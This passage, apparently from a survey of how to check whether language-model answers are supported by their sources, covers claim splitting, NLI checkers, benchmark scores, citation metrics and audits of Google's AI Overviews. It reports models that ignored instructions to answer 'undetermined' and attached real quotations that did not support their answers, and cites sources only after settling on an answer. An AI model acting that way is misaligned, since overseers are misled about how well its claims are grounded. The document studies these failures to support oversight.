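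A split therefore has to be complete as well as accurate. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WICE*, measured both for a method that shows GPT-3.5 six worked examples and asks it to split a sentence into individual facts. Crowdworkers checked the results for 700 sentences from Wikipedia. They found that 97.7% of the parts faithfully reported something in the original sentence, but that for 7.7% of the sentences the parts left something out. Newer models presumably split better, but no checker can recover what the split has dropped, so it seems worth also testing whether the parts together entail the original sentence. This test would catch a missing causal claim, for example, because "The seal had failed and the pressure fell" does not entail that one caused the other.

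Sentences are worth splitting into parts because they are often only partly right. WiCE, a dataset built by Kamoi and colleagues, pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite. The sentences have three parts on average. Annotators labelled each part, and a sentence counts as partly supported unless its parts are all supported or all unsupported.

| | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
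|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Parts of sentences | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

These shares do not describe Wikipedia in general, because Kamoi and colleagues kept only 16.3% of the sentences. They dropped those that were too simple or too long to be interesting, and those that an older NLI model easily confirmed. But the table shows how much detail a single label per sentence can hide. An ordinary NLI dataset would label most of the partly supported sentences "neutral", along with sentences that have no support at all.

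Some of the parts are themselves only partly supported. In these, annotators marked about a quarter of the words as unsupported.

### Finding the unsupported part

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) splits sentences more finely. Its method, QASemConsistency, turns a sentence into short question-answer pairs, each covering one relation between an event and something involved in it.

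One of their examples has the same fault as the pump summary. A news article reported that a man had died at home during a measles epidemic. Laboratory tests confirmed that he had measles, but the examination could not establish whether measles was the main cause of his death. A model's summary called him "a man who died of measles". An ordinary split keeps "The man died of measles" as one claim, and a verdict of "unsupported" then leaves it unclear whether the death or its cause is the problem. QASemConsistency asks two questions:

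- Who died? A man. (supported)
- How did someone die? From measles. (not supported)

For the pump, the same method would produce "What failed? The seal" and "What caused something? The failed seal". The log supports only the first answer, and the cause has its own question in the list.

Cattan and colleagues collected labels for 3,098 such pairs from summaries, biographies and search engine answers. For 27% of the events, some pairs were supported and others were not. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.72 on the news summaries. Agreement was only 0.35 when other annotators had marked unsupported words in the same collection of summaries. The new workers had more training, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Of the 74 summaries, ten had passed the earlier annotation but had pairs that the new workers marked as unsupported. On inspection,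 seven of the ten contained an error.

Finer splitting does not fully solve the problem. The program that writes the questions still misses some relations and gets others wrong, scoring about 76 out of 100 against human-written pairs for verbs and 72 for nouns. An answer can also contain an unsupported claim. In the published example, "Who was examined? A man who died of measles" counts as supported, although it repeats the claim that the article leaves open.

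### Searching the source and combining verdicts

Older NLI models can read only a short passage at once, so a checker has to divide a long source. The simplest rule is to score the claim against each passage and keep the highest score:

score(claim, document) = maximum over passages of *P*(entailed | claim, passage)

A model's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the passages it checks a claim against. In WiCE, a Wikipedia sentence comes with about 120 sentences of evidence, and a supported or partly supported one needs three of them on average. Kamoi and colleagues tested a version of Google's T5 trained on ANLI. It judged 41.9% of the Wikipedia sentences correctly when it compared them with one sentence of evidence at a time, and 75.1% when it saw passages of up to 256 tokens (a couple of hundred words). Rejecting every sentence would have scored about 67%. Training on WiCE raised the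 result to 79.1%, and giving the model the exact evidence annotators had picked raised it to 84.4%. People reached 92.0% on a sample of 50. Failure to find the right evidence therefore explains part of the gap between the model and people, but the model also misjudges evidence it has been given.

Taking the maximum has another weakness. A passage can support a claim that a later passage withdraws, as in *The Giving Tree*. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, deal with this by looking for contradictions too. Their system, HallDetect, cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 passages of different lengths. An NLI model compares each claim with all of them:

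score(claim) = max *P*(entailed) − max *P*(contradicted)

The two maxima may come from different passages. For an answer with *n* claims, the system then computes

risk = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/*n*)

It flags the answer if the risk reaches 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, it sets the risk to 1, so one clear contradiction is enough to flag the whole answer.

A plausible claim can still get through. Suppose the NLI model gives the claim about the failed seal a probability of 0.30 for entailment and 0.05 for contradiction, for a score of 0.25. If the answer has one other claim, which scores 0.95, the risk is 0.51 and the system flags the answer. Adding another claim that scores 0.95 lowers the risk to 0.39, so the answer passes even though the causal claim is no better supported than before.

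The strict alternative is to accept an answer only if the source supports every claim in it. This matches the meaning of "faithful", but a checker that wrongly rejects one claim then rejects the whole answer. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance of passing. An overseer is usually better off seeing the verdict on each claim, with the passage the checker relied on, than seeing a single score for the whole answer.

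### Training a checker on altered documents

Crowdsourced NLI pairs are poor training data for checking claims against documents because their sources are short and their claims are simple. Labeling real language model errors is expensive, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate training examples in two ways.

The first method starts with a human-written claim. A model splits it into atomic claims, and for each one GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For "The seal failed before the pressure fell", the two sentences might be "The technician found a failed seal on 3 March" and "The pressure was normal until 4 March, when it fell". GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all these sentences without stating the conclusion. This document supports the claim. To get one that doesn't, the program leaves out one sentence of a pair and has GPT-4 write the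 document again. GPT-4 also checks that what remains no longer entails the claim.

The other method starts from a real document to make the training material less artificial. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The program deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges whether the rest still supports each part of the summary. The program also pairs each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the document, which may cover the same subject without containing the fact needed to support the sentence.

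Like REAL, both methods show the model the same claim with a document that supports it and with another that does not, so the model cannot infer the label from the claim alone. Because the shortened document stays on the subject, many claims it no longer supports remain plausible, and these are the cases a checker most needs training on. The main weakness is that GPT-4 supplies the labels, so its errors about what follows from a text end up in the training data.

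The resulting model, MiniCheck, has 770 million parameters. It trained on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into "unsupported". It performed about as well as GPT-4 at one 400th of the cost, and it judged whole sentences without splitting them first. Kamoi and colleagues had found that splitting helped, but mostly for weaker models. On long paraphrases, it raised the score of the smaller of two T5 models from 83.7 to 86.1 and lowered the larger one's from 89.5 to 88.8. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a true paraphrase above a false one. A model that has learned to check every part of a sentence gains less from splitting, and judging the sentence whole avoids the risk of losing a word such as "caused" in the split.

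### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

To compare checkers, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into one benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which now has eleven. People labelled every claim in it as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims come from language models that were summarising, answering questions or writing with search results. The test set contains 29,320 claims, and 78% of them are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 78% of the time. The benchmark avoids rewarding this by using balanced accuracy:

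BAcc = ½ × (supported claims accepted / all supported claims + unsupported claims rejected / all unsupported claims)

Accepting every claim now scores 50%, as does guessing. The headline figure is the plain average over the eleven datasets, so WiCE, with 358 test claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, the largest, with 16,371.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. It scored 78.1, compared with 77.4 for a version of MiniCheck seven times its size. A copy trained on the same examples without the rationales scored 57.5.

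Both comparisons are hard to interpret. ThinknCheck trained on the benchmark's own development set, which comes from the same eleven datasets as the test set, while MiniCheck trained on synthetic examples. ThinknCheck's lead of 0.7 points could easily come from having learned these annotators' habits. The 57.5 scored by the model trained without rationales is also strangely low. It is barely above the 55.7 that the same model gets with no training, and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the version without rationales scored 21.7, far below chance. Something other than a lack of reasoning may have caused these low scores, since the original MiniCheck matched GPT-4 with fewer parameters and no written reasoning. The full ThinknCheck scored 64.7 on SciFact, compared with 50.0 for MiniCheck, which is better evidence that the rationales help.

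By November 2026, the five highest averages on the public leaderboard all belonged to decision models, which return a label and a probability but no text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, then reported 79.51 on the full test set, against 79.45 for the best of these models, nimble-v4-max. Their system asks up to three commercial models about each part of a claim and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. The score is uncertain by about a point either way, so the two systems are effectively tied. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they fixed the system before the test began, ran each claim once and published the system's verdicts.

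GauntletScore's clearest gain was on AggreFact-CNN, where the "claim" is a summary of several sentences. Most of these summaries are fully supported, and the rest tend to have a single wrong detail. GauntletScore scored 76.45 there, compared with 70.1 for the next best system on the leaderboard. It correctly judged 15 summaries that one of its component models got wrong when used alone. In eight of those cases, this seems to be because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. So splitting a long text before checking it still helps, even with strong models.

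### Equal scores, different errors

A balanced accuracy near 80 can come from a lenient checker or a strict one. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared Jev, a decision model, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the development set, 45 from each dataset. They paid special attention to the *false verification rate*, the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes:

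FVR = unsupported claims accepted / all unsupported claims

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, average of eleven datasets | 73.27% | 73.83% |
| Unsupported claims passed | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The difference in balanced accuracy is well within the noise, but the difference in unsupported claims passed is not. Jev passed 46 of 198 and Astra passed 28. The third row, calculated from the counts in the paper, shows that Astra also wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the claims that the documents support. Which is better depends on how the results are used. If a person reviews every flagged claim, a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve, while an unsupported claim that passes gets no further review and may lead the overseer to a wrong decision.

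Both scores are lower than those on the leaderboard, where Jev has 78.7. The sample is small, and one dataset in it has only four unsupported claims, so scores from different samples should not be compared.

Jev's probabilities allow a stricter check. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, it passed 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them. This figure may be somewhat optimistic because they tried several cut-offs on the same claims. Someone also still has to judge the other 65%. Agreement between models is a similar signal. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two of the component models confidently agreed that the source supported the claim in a fifth of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those cases.

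### Telling the checker what to look for

A checker that is a general language model also depends on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* shows how much, using the difference between faithfulness and factual correctness. It writes *R* ⊨ *c* when the reference text *R* supports the claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when it contradicts *c*. An answer *a* then fails the two tests under these conditions:

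- Faithfulness: *a* contains a claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold.
- Factual correctness: *a* contains a claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or which is specific enough to check and false.

The tests disagree about an answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, like the date of *Carousel*.

The researchers collected 900 answers to quiz-style questions from three small models. A person labelled each answer for factual correctness and found 499 correct and 401 incorrect. Several language models then judged the same answers twice, once with instructions that stressed faithfulness to a short reference answer and once with instructions that explained factual correctness. Adding up the counts for the three sets of answers gives:

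| Judge | Correct answers flagged: faithfulness instructions | Correct answers flagged: correctness instructions | Incorrect answers passed: faithfulness instructions | Incorrect answers passed: correctness instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |

A few sentences of instruction cut the share of correct answers that GPT-5.4 rejected from three quarters to 15%. Further tests with GPT-5-mini showed that the criterion in the instructions made the difference, not their length or layout. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, became too lenient under the correctness instructions, passing 260 of the 401 incorrect answers, up from 108.

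For someone checking a summary, the table's results mean almost the opposite. The flagged "correct" answers count as mistakes only because the human labels measured correctness. Many contained true additions that the reference did not support, which a faithfulness checker should catch. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer of these answers than GPT-5.4 under the same instructions. It may have accepted true additions despite being told to stick to the reference. Without human labels for faithfulness, the experiment can't show which model followed the instructions better.

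The instructions for a checker should say that a true claim still fails if the document doesn't support it. Do Rosario and Atef did this, and also told both systems to reject claims with a wrong number, a wrong date or too broad a scope. But before publication they found that only Jev's instructions listed wrong names as a reason to reject a claim, so they corrected Astra's instructions and ran Astra again.

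### When most claims are supported

Balanced accuracy weights supported and unsupported claims as if they were equally common. In practice, most claims in a decent summary are supported, so a larger share of the claims flagged as unsupported will be false alarms than balanced accuracy suggests.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 10 are unsupported, and a checker correctly classifies about 80% of the supported claims and 80% of the unsupported ones. That is slightly better than the best average on LLM-AggreFact.

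| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Only 2 of the 74 accepted claims (2.7%) are unsupported, compared with 10% of all claims before checking, so an overseer who reads only the accepted claims sees a much smaller share of errors. But 18 of the 26 flags (69%) are false alarms. Someone has to compare all 26 flagged claims with the source to find 8 errors, and may stop looking carefully after a run of false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson prefer a checker that raises fewer false alarms for this reason.

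Their published results allow the same calculation with real proportions.

| Dataset | Share of all claims that are unsupported | Balanced accuracy | Share of accepted claims that are unsupported | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 8% | 87.8% | 1% | 66% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 10% | 76.5% | 5% | 43% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 76% | 80.9% | 33% | 9% |

On FactCheck-GPT, a third of the claims that GauntletScore accepts are unsupported, even though its balanced accuracy there is above its average. Most claims in this dataset lack support because a model wrote them without a source and the evidence was found by a later search. An accepted claim on RAGTruth has a very different chance of being supported. Anyone who shows verdicts to an overseer should first use a human-checked sample to estimate how many unsupported claims the summaries contain.

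The example with 100 claims also assumes that the checker misses errors at random, which it probably doesn't. The two unsupported claims that pass are likely to be the most plausible ones, which an overseer is also least likely to question.

### What limits the scores

The best systems on LLM-AggreFact score between 78.5 and 79.5. Some of their apparent errors are surely the fault of the labels, since Seo and colleagues found many mistaken and ambiguous items in similar benchmarks. Jev and Astra misjudged the same 66 of the 495 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. Either hard claims or bad labels would produce this pattern. On one dataset, ExpertQA, the leading systems all score between 59 and 61, and Astra scored 46, which is worse than guessing. The labels deserve some suspicion when such different checkers all do so poorly on the same claims. Rao and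 colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's answers differed from about 21% of the development labels, and they left those claims out of their training data without determining whether the model or the label was right.

Contamination would push scores up instead. The test labels are public, and neither Hobbs and Hinson nor Do Rosario and Atef could rule out that the models had seen them in training. Tuning on the development set seems to matter less. GauntletScore scored 80.07 on the development claims its makers had used to adjust it, 79.26 on other claims from that set and 79.51 on the test. Because label errors and contamination affect scores in opposite directions, we can't tell from a score of 79.5 how well a system would do on clean labels it had never seen.

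ThinknCheck's most common real error on LLM-AggreFact was accepting a claim because it reused the document's wording, the shortcut that HANS exposed in 2019. When Rao and colleagues trained the model with rewards for correct verdicts, it relied on this shortcut even more. Another of ThinknCheck's errors was failing to combine evidence from several sentences. On pairs of right and wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, ThinknCheck scored 52.2% and MiniCheck 51.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GauntletScore was too strict on WiCE, where it rejected 29% of the supported claims, often because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

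Models also struggle with links between events. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) inserted errors of known types into faithful summaries and asked models to name the type of error. One type reverses a causal or temporal relation while leaving both events intact. GPT-5 correctly named this type for 16.67% of the reversed links, and OpenAI's o3 for none. Naming an error is harder than noticing it, and GPT-5 also reported errors in more than half of the summaries that had none, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would reject the claim. An eight-billion-parameter model that Bai and colleagues trained on 15,660 of their own examples reached 86.67%, which suggests that models can learn to name these errors, at least when the errors are generated the same way as those in the training data.

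In that recipe, Bai and colleagues reverse links that the source contains and add people, events and numbers that it lacks. They do not join two separately reported events with "caused", which is the error in the pump example. Such examples would be easy to make from any document that mentions a fault and a later problem without connecting them.

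## Citing a passage for each claim

An overseer who doubts a checker's verdict still has to find the relevant lines in the document. A citation beside each claim shortens that search, as long as the cited passage supports the claim. Systems can select the passage before, during or after writing each sentence.

### Before, during or after writing

Most systems write an answer and its citations together. A search program finds passages related to a question. A language model then receives the question and the numbered passages and writes an answer with one or more passage numbers after each sentence.

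An early related system is DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). It gave each answer with a quotation from a source, marked with a special syntax so that a program could confirm it was verbatim. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer, and their ratings trained a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. GopherCite used the reward model's scores to choose among candidate answers, to guide further training and to decline questions when confidence was low. In the same year, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues turned pairing an answer with a supporting passage into a standard task, Attributed QA. They used an NLI model to estimate whether each pair passed the AIS test.

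This approach doesn't ensure that the cited passage supports the sentence. The model predicts the passage number much as it predicts any other word, so it can cite a passage that is merely on the same subject.

Another option is to write the whole answer first, then search a collection of passages for support and insert citations. This is easy to add to an existing system. But the search usually finds a closest match even for a sentence that no passage supports, and by then the wording is fixed.

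Some systems select passages first and then write each sentence only from the selected text, so the citation exists before the sentence does. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues named their 2024 version "Attribute first, then generate". Al Ameen (2026) built a stricter version in *Reading Is Not Leaking* to find out what can be learned from a company's public records. A small neural network and a set of rules mark evidence in the records, and further rules compute answers from that evidence. These answers are based on the text but can still be wrong. One rule produced a headcount of 400 from a sentence about salary letters going to "around 400 of the team", but the company had 450 employees.

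The bigger risk is that the selection step misses something. When new articles stated 233 facts in unfamiliar phrasing, Al Ameen's program answered only 38 of the matching questions correctly, and a version with a retrained network answered 64.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that many later papers use to measure citations. In ALCE, an NLI model φ compares each sentence *s* with its set of cited passages *C* and outputs 1 if the passages entail the sentence and 0 if they do not.

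*Citation recall* measures whether an answer's citations fully support its sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* measures whether the citations are useful. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

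φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

Suppose the source is the pump log and three of its sentences are the passages. Passage A records the inspection on 3 March, B records the technician's discovery that the seal had failed, and C records the fall in pressure. A summary has two sentences and three citations.

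| Sentence | Recall | Citation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seal had failed. | 1 | A | 0, because B is enough without it |
| | | B | 1 |
| The failed seal caused the pressure to fall below 2 bar. | 0 | C | 0, because the sentence lacks support |

Recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/3. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two into a single score, F1:

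F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this summary, F1 is 0.4. Also citing B after the second sentence would lower precision to 1/4 without raising recall, because B and C together still don't give a cause.

The zero for passage C is harsh, because C supports part of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overlooks partial support. The choice of measure can greatly change the scores. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's measure and with a revised one, and the precision of one set of GPT-3.5 answers rose from 39.5% to 72.3%.

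A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying out a retrieved passage and citing it, even if the result is a poor answer, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

The table compares citing while writing with citing afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with the passages in its context, and a much smaller model, Granite-3.2-8B, then added new citations. The ChatGPT rows are not comparable with the Llama rows.

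| Who wrote the answer | Who cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with five passages | ChatGPT, while writing | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | a search program, afterwards | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama, with passages | Llama, while writing | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama, with passages | Granite, afterwards | 54.8 | 65.9 |

Citing late does not seem to be the main problem. Granite left more sentences without full support than Llama but added fewer useless citations, and their F1 scores were almost identical. The big drop came when ChatGPT wrote without any passages. Its answers from memory were nearly as correct as the others (38.3 against 40.4), so checking only the facts would hardly have revealed the difference.

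Even when given passages, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not fully support around half of their answers to open-ended "why" and "how" questions. Having ChatGPT write four answers to each of the factual questions and keeping the one with the best recall raised recall from 73.6 to 84.8. The same NLI model chose and graded the answers, which inflates the result, but human evaluators also found the citations better.

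### When a passage is relevant but insufficient

ALCE's recall scores a sentence zero whether its source contradicts it or the sentence goes slightly beyond the source. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AttrScore, a framework with separate labels for these cases. A claim is *attributable* if the reference fully supports it, *contradictory* if it conflicts with the reference, and *extrapolatory* if the reference lacks the information needed to confirm it.

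In their example of an extrapolatory claim, a search engine states that the highest average petrol price in the US in June 2022 was $6.34 a gallon, in California. The cited news article gives the national average and reports that prices in ten states exceeded $5. The article covers the right subject, period and country, but it does not confirm the figure for California.

"Extrapolatory" is close to "neutral" in NLI, and it is the right label for the claim about what caused the pump's pressure to fall. Separating extrapolatory claims from contradictory ones is useful because a contradictory claim needs correcting, while an extrapolatory one may need only a better source.

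GPT-4 identified extrapolatory claims well on 242 examples from Microsoft's New Bing search engine, with an F1 score of 89.6. Its F1 score was 87.3 for attributable claims but 45.0 for contradictory ones, which it mostly accepted. For instance, it accepted an average salary of $131,930 when the reference gave $132,147. New Bing ran on GPT-4, so the model was partly evaluating its own output. On examples that Yue and colleagues built from question-answering datasets, its F1 score for extrapolatory claims was only 61.5.

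Their method of constructing examples also produced some very easy ones. To make an extrapolatory pair for a question about which apostle had a thorn in his side, they replaced the correct Wikipedia article with one about the letter thorn. A model can reject that pair by noticing that the article is about a different subject, but that won't help it with the petrol prices example.

### Why automatic evaluators err

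Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) built *AttributionBench* by combining seven datasets of claims and cited evidence, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 scored only around 80% on macro-F1, even after they fine-tuned it for the task. To find out why, they read 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made while reasoning step by step.

In 66.0% of these, the model had mishandled a detail. One claim was that a man had been an important member of the Party but became a traitor. The evidence described him as an apparent Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim on the grounds that falling out of favour "aligns with" becoming a traitor. When the model wrongly accepted a claim of this type, it had missed a detail of the claim in 43% of cases and made an unjustified inference in 41%. When it wrongly rejected a claim, it had often failed to make an inference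 that people find easy.

Another 26.8% of the errors arose because annotators had usually read the whole web page, while the model received only an extract. A label that is correct given the full page can be wrong given only the extract.

One published example of this mismatch is doubtful, though. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Li and colleagues consider the claim impossible to reach from this extract, but 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the extract supports the claim if we assume that "the finals" means the World Cup. GPT-3.5 put Ireland's last appearance in 1994, so it seems to have misread the extract or subtracted incorrectly.

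Stricter prompts hardly helped, because they made GPT-3.5 accept fewer unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones. Showing the model the user's question did not help either, because it sometimes rejected a supported claim for not answering the question.

Progress since then varies widely by dataset. On ExpertQA, one of the seven, the best score in 2024 was 61.8, and the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact still score only 59 to 61 on its ExpertQA claims. The two benchmarks select claims and calculate scores differently, but two years of rapid progress elsewhere should have brought at least some improvement. If some labels depend on parts of a page the model never sees, that would explain why scores haven't risen.

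The gains are clearer on scientific citations. In *Ref Verifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) tested several models on 100 biomedical citations, supplying the models with the relevant passages. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, judged 59% to 65% of the citations correctly, depending on how much it reasoned. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 72% or 73% correctly at every level of reasoning, but no more than 64% when it relied on passages the tool had found.

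These figures count "partially supported" as supported. On SciFact, Terra scored 91% under that rule but 65% when Mocan and colleagues counted partial support as insufficient information. Anyone comparing such scores needs to know which rule was used, since an overseer may not want a partially supported claim to pass.

### Citations that played no part in the answer

A passage can support a claim without having influenced it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory, then find a retrieved page that agrees and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and causally affected it. This is stricter than the usual sense of a faithful answer, which requires only that the source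 support the answer.

When a separate step adds citations after an answer is written, they don't reflect how the model produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues asked whether the same is true of a model that supplies its own citations. They chose Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

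The experiment had four steps:

1. Command R+ answered questions from real users with the help of five retrieved passages, and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document with no explanation.
3. Command R+ answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the phrase reappeared in the answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

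The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. A bare phrase added to the end of a page isn't evidence for any claim, so these citations probably came from matching words.

The claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes beyond what the experiment shows. The experiment measured how often one model cited a planted phrase, not how many of its normal citations are post-rationalized. The model may have taken its answer from a genuine passage and then cited the altered one as well. In a document already about penguins, the added words "Emperor penguin" could look like support even to a careful reader.

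When an overseer checks a single claim, it hardly matters whether the model found the cited passage before or after settling on its answer. If a log entails that a seal had failed, the overseer can accept that claim however the model arrived at it. The order matters more when the overseer relies on the citations as a whole. A model that settles on an answer and then looks for support can cite the one page that agrees and ignore three that don't, and every citation will still pass inspection. Such a model will also give the same answer when the sources don't support it, and cite whatever passage comes closest.

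### Real quotations that prove nothing

GopherCite's verbatim check catches invented quotations, but a real quotation can still fail to support the sentence next to it. To measure how often this happens, Al Ameen gave four language models the complete public records of 16 invented companies and asked them questions such as whether a company was preparing a funding round. The instructions were to use only the records, quote them exactly and answer "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient.

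Judges who did not know the correct answers then decided whether the quoted evidence established each answer. The table covers only correct answers whose quotations were all verbatim. For the last column, Al Ameen added 64 articles that plainly stated many of the missing facts.

| Model | Evidence establishes the answer, original records | With added articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 of 54 (65%) | 228 of 253 (90%) |
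| Gemma 4 26B | 27 of 90 (30%) | 189 of 257 (74%) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 42 of 156 (27%) | 263 of 356 (74%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 98 (3%) | 91 of 190 (48%) |

Most companies are not preparing a funding round at any given time, so "no" is a good guess, but companies rarely publish a denial that could be quoted to support it. The models often guessed anyway and supplied a quotation. One "no" came with a real quotation about the previous year's accounts, which gave no reason to believe the answer.

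The last column suggests that the models can find good evidence when it exists, but their quotations were least reliable when the records lacked the answer, which is when an overseer most needs a warning. Al Ameen designed the rival system that the models were compared with, but a second judge agreed with the first on 109 of 120 answers from the original records.

### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

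AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results, with links to supporting pages. More than two billion people see them. To check the links, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Their program ran each search from the same US location, in a new browser with no history. Google showed an overview for 7,583 searches (13.7%), and for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions.

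The program saved each overview and the text of its cited pages. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with all the pages cited in that overview, producing 98,020 verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | a cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | the pages support it only loosely or by inference | 4.4% |
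| Ambiguous | the cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | a cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | no retrieved text addresses the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two as consistent, which leaves 11.0% inconsistent: 4.1% conflict with the cited pages, and the retrieved text does not address the other 7.0%. In one overview, Artemis II was described as a mission that would orbit the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

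Counting "vague" as consistent is lenient. In the published example, an overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and mentioned how long the ceremony usually lasts. The claim is plausible but unsupported. If all the vague claims were like this, the share of inconsistent claims would be 15.4%.

Two people reviewed the claims that Grok had extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but Grok had missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, so the audit never checked them. Two people then judged 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label. After settling their differences, they agreed with Grok on 98 and found it too lenient on the other two.

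That is a strong result for the three labels that make up the 11.0%, although 20 verdicts per label is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that Grok rarely missed an unsupported claim, because the reviewers saw only 20 of the 82,933 "clear" verdicts. They also judged each claim against the references Grok had matched to it, so they could easily have overlooked relevant text elsewhere.

"Omitted" means that a claim was missing from the text the program retrieved, which was not always the text Google had used. The program skipped social media and video sites, which supplied 14.2% of the links. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the skipped pages supported all of those claims, the inconsistent share would fall to about 5.3%. But a page that contradicts a claim still does so when another page supports it, so the share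 would be 6.7% if only the omitted claims were reclassified.

Pages with live information could also change in the hours or days before the program saved them. An overview might correctly report a forecast of 15 degrees that the weather site later revised. Mostly for this reason, only 48.2% of claims in the climate category were consistent. Paywalls affected fewer than 1% of pages. These gaps mostly make overviews look worse than they are, though the lenient "vague" label has the opposite effect.

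Retrieval can be much harder in other fields. Ref Verifier could download only 57.6% of 992 works cited in scientific papers, and only 35% of those in biomedicine. Most of the missing works had no free copy online or no identifier to search for.

### The same system on medical questions

An audit from October 2026 found much worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations. The median question was 31 words, which is long for a web search.

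| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of searches | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Searches with an overview | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| Unit checked | atomic claim | paragraph or bullet point |
| Compared with | every retrieved page the overview cites | only the pages cited for that unit |
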